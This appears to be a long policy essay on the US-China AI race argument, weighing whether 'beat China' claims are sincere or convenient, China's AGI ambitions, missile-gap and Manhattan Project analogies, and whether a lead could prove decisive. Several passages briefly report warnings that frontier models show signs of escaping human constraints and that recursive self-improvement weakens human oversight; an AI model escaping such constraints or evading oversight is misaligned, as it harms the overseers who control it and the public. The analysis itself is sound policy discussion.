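In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reason was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were, not that it would help China. A year later he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans.

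The next target was state regulation in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. A trade group's leader called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it used much the same argument. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds. He, too, said in the order that the country was in a race with adversaries.

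OpenAI used the argument to support a much longer list of requests in its March 2025 submission to the officials writing the Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and let companies train on copyrighted material.

By September 2026 the argument had a new opponent in Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was calling on the industry to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that if the government regulated AI, "China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", but also said that AI companies could regulate themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson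 says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). These positions are hard to reconcile, because if slowing down would hand China the lead, a voluntary slowdown would do so as surely as a compulsory one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used stronger language but reached a less one-sided position. Early in the month he said that if China won there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On September 15 he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source AI to compete (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). But a week later he said the government would not shield AI companies from liability for harm (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). By November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before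 release (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had been more reluctant at the September summit, where he said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The argument has had mixed success. It suited an administration that already wanted lighter regulation, but it won only one vote in the Senate. Trump has used it against opponents of data centers, yet state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centers at a record pace in September 2026.

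### Sincere concern and commercial convenience

There is good evidence that many officials mean what they say about China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject, so officials were raising it in private as well as in speeches. Politicians in both parties share the concern. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI will fall behind "everywhere", and Vice President Vance fears that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

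The best evidence that a belief is sincere is a willingness to lose money over it. The US government's chip controls have cost Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, a great deal of business. Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, although this also made its models harder to copy.

The evidence that people invoke China because it is convenient is at least as good. In 2018, when senators questioned him after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American companies' use of technologies such as facial recognition would make them fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar construction program to beat China, and soon afterward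 started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Most of these examples come from a single article, whose author has a stake in the debate as a coauthor of a forthcoming paper on the subject. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy. But each company's plan for beating China matches its business, and this pattern is the most telling because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of motives. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, which means selling more chips. Anthropic, which makes models rather than chips, wants to keep chips from China. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), American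 developers also want the government to restrict distillation. This would protect their products from cheap imitations. These companies could all sincerely fear China and still choose responses that serve their own interests.

Chinese commentators have the same suspicion of those who want to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The newspaper is hardly neutral, but Amodei's proposal did include tighter chip controls and action against distillation by Chinese companies.

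### Would the companies spend the money anyway?

The share of AI spending that rivalry with China causes is

(S − S₀) ÷ S

where S is what American companies spend and S₀ is what they would spend if China had no AI industry. Nobody can observe S₀, but the timing of the spending gives some idea of it.

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made capital investments of about $150 billion in 2023 and nearly $250 billion in 2024. China was not an obvious threat at the time. Chow recalls that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China. The companies faced a more immediate threat from competitors at home, since ChatGPT had alarmed Google and given Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, a chance to take Google's customers.

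If fear of China were the main cause, spending should have grown much faster after R1 than before. The four companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, 2.6 times what they spent in 2024, which is again growth of just over 60 percent a year. They have since raised their plans, so the true rate is somewhat higher, but growth did not rise sharply after R1. This suggests that competition among American companies was enough to start the boom and could have sustained much of it, though growth might have slowed without Chinese competition.

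Nor is the government buying enough AI to explain the boom. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for 2024 was less than 1 percent of what the four companies invested that year. And a cheap Chinese model can discourage investment, because it lowers the prices that American developers can charge and so the return on their data centers. This was the fear behind the fall in Nvidia's shares in 2025. K3 revived it, although analysts still expected demand for compute to keep rising, as Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*

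Rivalry probably matters more by removing obstacles to building. Suppose looser federal rules let the four companies invest 10 percent more in 2026 than they otherwise could, and half of the loosening happened because of China. Rivalry would then account for about $30 billion of the $650 billion, or less than 5 percent. Both assumptions are invented, and larger ones would give a larger share. The calculation also leaves out rivalry's effect on safety rules, which may be large even if spending barely changes.

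Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the companies as racing mainly for market share and investors' cash. Amodei partly agrees, and has written that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf believes Amodei's concern about safety is genuine but comes second to Anthropic's ambitions, since the company was going ahead with plans for a public share offering.

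Several kinds of evidence could better separate the two causes. One is whether companies change their investment plans more in the weeks after a major Chinese model release than after an equally good American one. If they do, rivalry between the countries has an effect of its own. Private documents would also help. A company that mentions China throughout a submission to the government but hardly at all in its board papers is probably using the argument for convenience. Share offerings are useful too, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors about why it is spending their money.

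Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. A Chinese slowdown that outsiders could verify would be the clearest test of whether fear of China is why American companies are building faster. If they kept accelerating anyway, they would need a reason other than China for doing so.

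## Whether China is running the race Americans describe

Americans who want to build AI faster because of China usually assume that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Chinese policy documents mostly describe a different goal, using AI throughout the economy. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence, and some Chinese laboratories are doing research that could lead to either.

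### What the government asks for

The State Council's AI+ Initiative, issued in August 2025, set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in areas such as science, industry, consumer services and public administration. Transformer points out that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and address demographic problems.

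The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, does mention AGI. In the translation used in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, it directs officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Transformer reads "explore" as a sign that the government has not committed to any approach. Qian gives more weight to where the phrase appears. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which was a safe reading in 2017. The 2026 plan, however, deals with general-purpose large models separately, so its drafters probably meant something more by AGI. But they left AGI out of the plan's executive summary.

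Officials have since talked about both adoption and advanced research. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, listed breakthroughs in models, compute and data first among its five lines of work on AI, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). By November the agency was saying that practical uses would drive innovation, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *“十五五”时期我国将深化拓展“人工智能+”行动* (2026). In August a vice minister of industry announced that more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers already used AI (Zhao and Zhou, *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间*, 2026). The vice minister also promised support for advanced training chips.

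The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its wording. A state rushing to build superintelligence would probably pool its scarce chips and buy every good chip it could get. Transformer found no concerted move to pool chips, and after the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval to buy them. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. Beijing was apparently willing to slow its AI developers to help its own chip industry grow.

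### What the companies say and spend

The boldest statement came from Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who in September 2025 called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal" (translation in Johnson, 2025). Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek is betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. Tang's four priorities were long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and safety governance, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

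Chinese AI companies have much smaller budgets than American ones. Alibaba's planned $18 billion a year is roughly a ninth of the 2026 average for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. That comparison is out of date because Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) on July 9, 2026, and said it would spend all the money by the end of 2027 (Zimubang, *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, 2026). DeepSeek does not publish accounts, so estimates of its spending are mostly guesswork.

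Chinese companies cannot buy enough advanced chips to spend as much as American companies do, so their smaller budgets are weak evidence that they are less ambitious. The shortage may even have influenced what they mean by AGI. Many leading Chinese researchers believe that general intelligence requires embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a robot or other machine and learns from what happens when it acts. Wu argues that a model trained only on existing data can never get beyond what people have already expressed. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes giving a "brain" hands and feet and feeding the results of its actions back into training.

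Qian suggests that researchers who are short of chips have a reason to prefer theories in which factories and robots matter more than compute. Yang Jianlei comes close to admitting this in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article in the Party journal Hongqi Wengao. Yang concedes that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, and hopes this pressure will free the country from the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity. Still, people can sincerely believe a convenient theory, and some American researchers are also working on models of the physical world.

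Other Chinese work looks much more like the recursive self-improvement that American developers talk about. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds records of its own work back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company with a reputation for caring only about sales, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organization used the term "recursive self-improvement". By November, though, Tang was openly calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would make human oversight harder, as Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

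### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, says each company had its own commercial reason for giving its models away. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build products on its models. The chip shortage is another reason, since a developer that cannot serve users worldwide from its own data centers can still reach those who run its models on their own hardware. Foreign customers can also run an open model without sending their data to China.

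The government takes pride in how widely these models have spread. The vice minister of industry put worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. But Graylin thinks the strategy came from competition among companies rather than a national plan, and notes that before January 2025 the government had little idea what DeepSeek had achieved.

The open release of Chinese models fits poorly with a state race to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expected the first superintelligence to dominate everyone else, they would have good reason to stop their companies from giving their best work to American competitors. But a developer that is behind gives away less by publishing, so Chinese leaders might tolerate open release now and end it once a Chinese model takes the lead.

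There are some signs of change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) reports that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have begun to keep some models closed to make money. It also cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. ChinaTalk's writers estimated what would happen when a Chinese company matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Three gave, on average, a 52 percent chance that the government would let selected organizations use the model first, a 33 percent chance of ordinary release and a 15 percent chance that the state would keep it secret. A fourth thought secrecy the most likely outcome, at 45 percent.

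As of December 2026, the strongest Chinese models were still mostly open. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, four months after the Reuters report. If the releases stop, outsiders will have difficulty telling why, because a company might want revenue and a government might fear hackers without either trying to win a race to superintelligence.

### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026). After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, Qing Yuan calls it "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people did not expect, and could even threaten human survival.

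Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Official writing had recently been more dismissive. Yang's June article had treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding of the technology. In September, Beijing rejected American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times.

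The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and some readers regard it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. Qing Yuan asks governments to leave room for industry to experiment, criticizes "individual countries" for their export controls, and proposes that cooperation start with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, but does not call for slowing down. Still, the journal's editors did not treat the warning as a mistake, since Qiushi's website reprinted the passage on November 27 (*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026).

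Xi Jinping had already said in July that AI must always remain under human control. The new element was the specific danger, an AI that improves quickly and acquires goals of its own. The essay is therefore good evidence that people close to the Party leadership take loss of control seriously, and it weakens the argument that Beijing sees AI as just another industrial technology. A government that believes an intelligence explosion is possible has reason both to prevent one and to want control of it.

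### An American projection, or a misreading of China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Sheehan argues that the Party has long judged AI by how it can serve the Party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. On this view, Americans project their own hopes and fears about superintelligence onto China.

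Some anecdotal evidence supports the idea that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Johnson replies that a practical approach to AI is compatible with a desire for AGI. The Chinese state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products. Johnson's evidence is uneven, since it includes a remark about superintelligence by Wu, an executive who sells cloud services and does not speak for the Party. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) make a stronger case in *Wuhan's AI Development*, which found that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring other routes to AGI, including embodied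 AI, so public money already supports the goal.

Qian goes further and doubts that stated aims matter much. Automating software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, so Chinese developers may build the same capabilities as American ones without announcing a race. Analysts who search official documents for the terms Americans use would then miss this work.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a race. The evidence up to December 2026 is against a race between the two governments to be first to superintelligence, but there is plainly one between companies in the two countries to make general-purpose models more capable as fast as their chips allow. The race between companies is enough to create a risk of loss of control, because a dangerous model is no safer if its developer thinks of it as a tool for manufacturing. China's intentions matter more for deciding how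 hostile American policy should be and whether an agreement is possible.

China's intentions could also change much faster than its capabilities. The Politburo could adopt superintelligence as a national goal in a day, but Huawei would need years to make up the chip deficit. The United States would therefore probably have some time to react, though if China pooled its chips, that time would be shorter than the production figures suggest. The United States also might not notice right away. ChinaTalk points out that nobody has a reliable estimate of China's compute, since satellite pictures of a data center do not show which chips are inside.

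### The missile gap

Americans have misjudged a rival's weapons program before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. Many American officials and journalists concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. American intelligence estimates changed as follows:

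| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in September 1961 | 4 |

The 1958 forecast of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in 1961 was up to 125 times too high. Analysts had few direct observations before spy satellites began returning pictures in August 1960, so they relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could produce. They may have been right about what the factories could build, but the first Soviet missile was slow to fuel and needed an enormous launch site, and Soviet leaders chose to build very few and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev also boasted about mass production, which made the high estimates more believable.

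John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. By the autumn of 1961 his administration knew that the United States was ahead, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force during the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by 1970. The mistaken belief in a gap had helped to produce an arms race, though the American buildup was not the only cause.

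This history is a warning to those who say that Chinese capability matters more than Chinese aims, because analysts in 1958 assumed much the same about the Soviet Union. The comparison fails in other respects. Capable Chinese models exist, and researchers can download and test them. Most of the Soviet missiles that analysts feared did not exist, and nobody in Washington could inspect the ones that did. Most American officials also now say that their country is ahead, whereas in 1958 the fear was that it was behind.

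Intelligence agencies also sometimes underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949.

### The German atomic bomb

The fear that started the Manhattan Project was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In November 1944 the Alsos Mission, an Allied team that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research, found the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. German scientists had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

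By then the American project had other purposes. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had discussed using the bomb against Japan. The government had spent much of the project's eventual $2 billion budget, and officials expected Congress to ask what the money had bought. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more proof that Germany had no chance of building the bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of 1944 because the German threat had gone, but almost none of his colleagues left for that reason.

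American AI companies might likewise continue at full speed if they learned that China was not seeking superintelligence, because they also compete with one another. But in 1944 the United States was fighting a world war, and one government controlled the Manhattan Project and could have ended it with an order. The German program was also years from success, while the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so proof that Beijing had no interest in superintelligence would not rule out a Chinese company building it.

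## Why a large lead is thought to be decisive

Anyone who fears that a Chinese company will build superintelligence first has to explain why being first would matter so much. In most technologies, a country that is six months late loses some sales and then catches up. The argument that AI is different has five premises:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do AI research.
2. Once they do, progress will speed itself up.
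3. A small lead will then become a large one.
4. The country with a large lead can turn it into military, cyber and economic dominance.
5. It is better for a democracy to hold that dominance than for the Chinese government to hold it.

Someone who accepts all five has a reason to make almost any sacrifice to stay ahead. But proponents of the argument mean different things by dominance, so an objection that refutes the strongest version may not refute a weaker one.

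### From world domination to a bargaining position

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, who quotes the definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, and the second is that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment. The first claim could easily be true even if the second is false.

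Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead over Iraq. The American lead of late 2026, roughly three to nine months, would be equivalent to two and a half to seven and a half years. He thinks even a lead of months could be decisive if progress is fast enough.

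Amodei proposed something milder in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also in 2024. In the passage Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies, which Amodei calls an "entente", would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. Amodei's language has since become stronger. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in 2026, compares a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

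Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 essay on competition with China, gives the most detailed recent version of this argument. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and describes what 2028 might look like if they succeed and if they fail.

In the first scenario, the US government has cut off most of China's access to American chips and models. American models are one to two years ahead and the lead is growing, so China cannot match a 2028 breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies. The United States uses its position to deter aggression and press Beijing to cooperate, including on AI safety.

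In the second scenario, the US government has left the controls unchanged or loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, and its hackers get further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba build data centers around the world and offer cheap models that are good enough for most customers.

In the second scenario, the United States still has better models than China, by about as much as in 2026, but China gains from adoption and low prices. Anthropic's own bad outcome is therefore partly one in which a lead in models does not bring dominance. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage", which is far from the world domination Bostrom discusses.

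### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The first two premises look stronger than they did when Aschenbrenner was writing. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagined because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit progress. He had changed his mind by September 2026, when he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

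*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks.

The second premise, however, requires progress to keep accelerating, so each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. AI tools could instead double the speed of research once and leave it there. Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will keep accelerating. They point out that performance improves with the logarithm of compute, so if ten times the compute yields one step of improvement, the next step takes a hundred times the original amount. AI researchers would have to get better faster than their problems got harder. The speedup Amodei describes had lasted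 only a few months, which is too short to tell whether it was a single jump or the start of a continuing acceleration.

### How a fixed delay can become a growing advantage

Let A be a country's level of AI ability, and t the time in years. If ability grows exponentially at a rate r, then a leader who is d years ahead of a follower always has

e^(r × d)

times the follower's ability. Time does not appear in this expression, so the ratio never changes. On the task-length measure used earlier, which doubles every 5.5 months, a lead of 12 months means handling tasks about 4.5 times as long, and a lead of 24 months means about 21 times. Those are large advantages, but waiting does not make them any larger.

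The third premise needs growth that is faster than exponential. A simple example is

dA/dt = A²

One A is there because better technology is a better base to build on, as in exponential growth. The other is there because the AI systems doing the research also improve in proportion to A. Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − t). A follower three months behind goes through exactly the same levels a quarter of a year later:

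| Time in years | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 to 1 |

The follower is three months behind in every row and never slows down, yet its disadvantage keeps growing. This is why Aschenbrenner can think a lead of months might be decisive, and why a lag that has held steady for two years is only somewhat reassuring.

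The equation also gives infinite ability at t = 1, which is impossible, so something must slow the growth before then. How much of the advantage remains depends on what slows the growth and when.

A ceiling on ability would completely remove the leader's advantage in ability. Suppose A cannot exceed 10. The leader reaches that level at t = 0.9 with an advantage of 3.5 to 1, and the follower catches up three months later. Any other lasting advantage depends on what the leader did while it was briefly ahead.

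A shortage of chips would have a less drastic effect. Suppose that once a country reaches A = 4, its chips limit it to a fixed amount of progress a year, equal to the pace it had reached by then. The ratio is 2 to 1 at t = 1 and falls to 1.2 to 1 a year later. These figures assume that both countries have equal hardware. If the American chips allowed 1.9 times as much progress a year, the speed advantage Parrack estimated for a single American developer, the ratio would eventually approach 1.9 to 1. A hardware limit therefore favors the country with more hardware. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage".

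Copying weakens the third premise most directly, because it shortens the follower's delay. In the example, the ratio at time t is 1 + d ÷ (1 − t), where d is the delay in years. If the follower can copy enough to cut its delay from 0.25 years to 0.05, or about two and a half weeks, the ratio at t = 0.9 drops from 3.5 to 1.5. A follower that stole the leader's finished model would have no delay.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that racing ahead helps competitors catch up. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. They also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is easy, and warned in 2024 that China could steal a model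 able to do AI research, take fewer precautions with it, and reach superintelligence before the United States.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on advanced chips. These leads rest on factories, enormous investment and know-how that nobody has fully written down. Arbel and Tokson contrast them with AI, but advanced AI chips depend on that same lithography. The hardware behind the American lead therefore spreads to competitors much more slowly than the algorithms do. The algorithms would also spread more slowly if a developer kept its best models to itself while they were improving one another. Competitors could not query those models to distill them, though they could still send spies or hire away the developer's researchers.

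### Mythos Preview and cyber power

The fourth premise is easiest to test in computer security, where a model can be useful as soon as it exists. Amodei considers Claude Mythos Preview proof "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools that matter to national strategy. According to Anthropic, access to the model let the makers of the Firefox browser fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

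This is good evidence that a few months can matter. Whoever has such a model first can find flaws that nobody else knows about and choose whether to repair or exploit them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released three months later, was still well behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws, so the advantage lasted at least that long.

But the Firefox figure counts repaired flaws, which a later Chinese model cannot use. A leader that uses its months of lead for defense therefore becomes safer but gains no power over its rival. Attacking is harder than finding flaws. Mateusz discusses Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It took several years to prepare, and much of the work was gathering intelligence about the target and arranging a way in. AI has little training data for that kind of work. China also has far more technical staff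 than Iran, and would have strong reasons to guard its most important systems if it knew it was behind. Mythos Preview shows that a lead in models can have strategic value, but it does not come close to showing that such a lead would disarm a major power.

### Nuclear deterrence

China has nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted to dominate it would need a way to prevent or survive retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. He sees an early sign of what superior defenses can do in Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel, when Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones.

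A 99 percent interception rate is excellent against conventional weapons, but it would let through an average of three out of 300 nuclear missiles. If each interception is independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A 95 percent chance of stopping them all would require a failure rate of about one in 5,800.

Aschenbrenner's plan combines interception with sabotage, which helps it considerably. If sabotage destroyed 95 percent of the missiles on the ground, the same defense would have an 86 percent chance of stopping all 15 that remained. There would still be about a one in seven chance of at least one nuclear explosion, and the attacking government would have to trust systems it had never used against a real nuclear force.

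The defender would also adapt. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to hack. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can know, and suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their caution is fair, but it applies equally to Aschenbrenner's statement that it would be "no contest". Disarming a nuclear power seems to require technology far beyond today's, built in large numbers and extraordinarily reliable, and a lead of a few months would leave very little time to achieve that.

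### Factories, armies and economies

Bostrom's definition mentions "technological and other advantages", and the non-technological ones take longer to acquire. Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones. Someone must obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the engineers and organize the units that will use the drones. China has large manufacturing capacity, and Aschenbrenner himself says it built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

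Faster production could cancel a rival's lead in design. Suppose American AI designs a much better drone in 2028 and Chinese AI designs an equally good one in 2029. If American industry needs three years to make the drone in quantity and Chinese industry needs two, both armies would get their new drones in 2031.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI will also automate labor, so robot factories will multiply and production will speed up too. Anthropic argues more narrowly that a government can field a new ability, such as autonomous targeting or drone coordination, "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software that runs on drones an army already owns, but much less so for a new aircraft or a missile shield. A short lead should therefore matter most in hacking, intelligence analysis and the control of existing weapons, and least in anything that needs a new supply chain.

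The economic value of a lead also depends on whether the follower starts late or never starts. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could raise growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leading economies would "trounce those behind". If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first is ten times as large after ten years. But if the second also begins growing at 30 percent one year after the first, the first is only 26 percent larger, and a two-year delay makes it 59 percent larger. For AI to bring lasting economic dominance, the leader would have to stop the follower from ever having its own boom. Arbel and Tokson see little in the market for AI that would prevent that boom. Customers switch between models easily, and a model, unlike a telephone network, does not become much more valuable to each user as more people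 use it.

### What a leader could do with its advantage

Even a very large advantage may not get a country what it wants. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. In the 1950s it had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union and did not attack. The United States could have done much more damage in all these cases but chose not to, and it would probably show the same restraint toward China. A government that would never use an advantage to destroy its rival has to be able to say what else it would do before the rival catches up.

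This is also the most serious form of the complaint that the race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could secure a lasting win only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They consider this a moral abomination and think anyone who intends it should say so openly.

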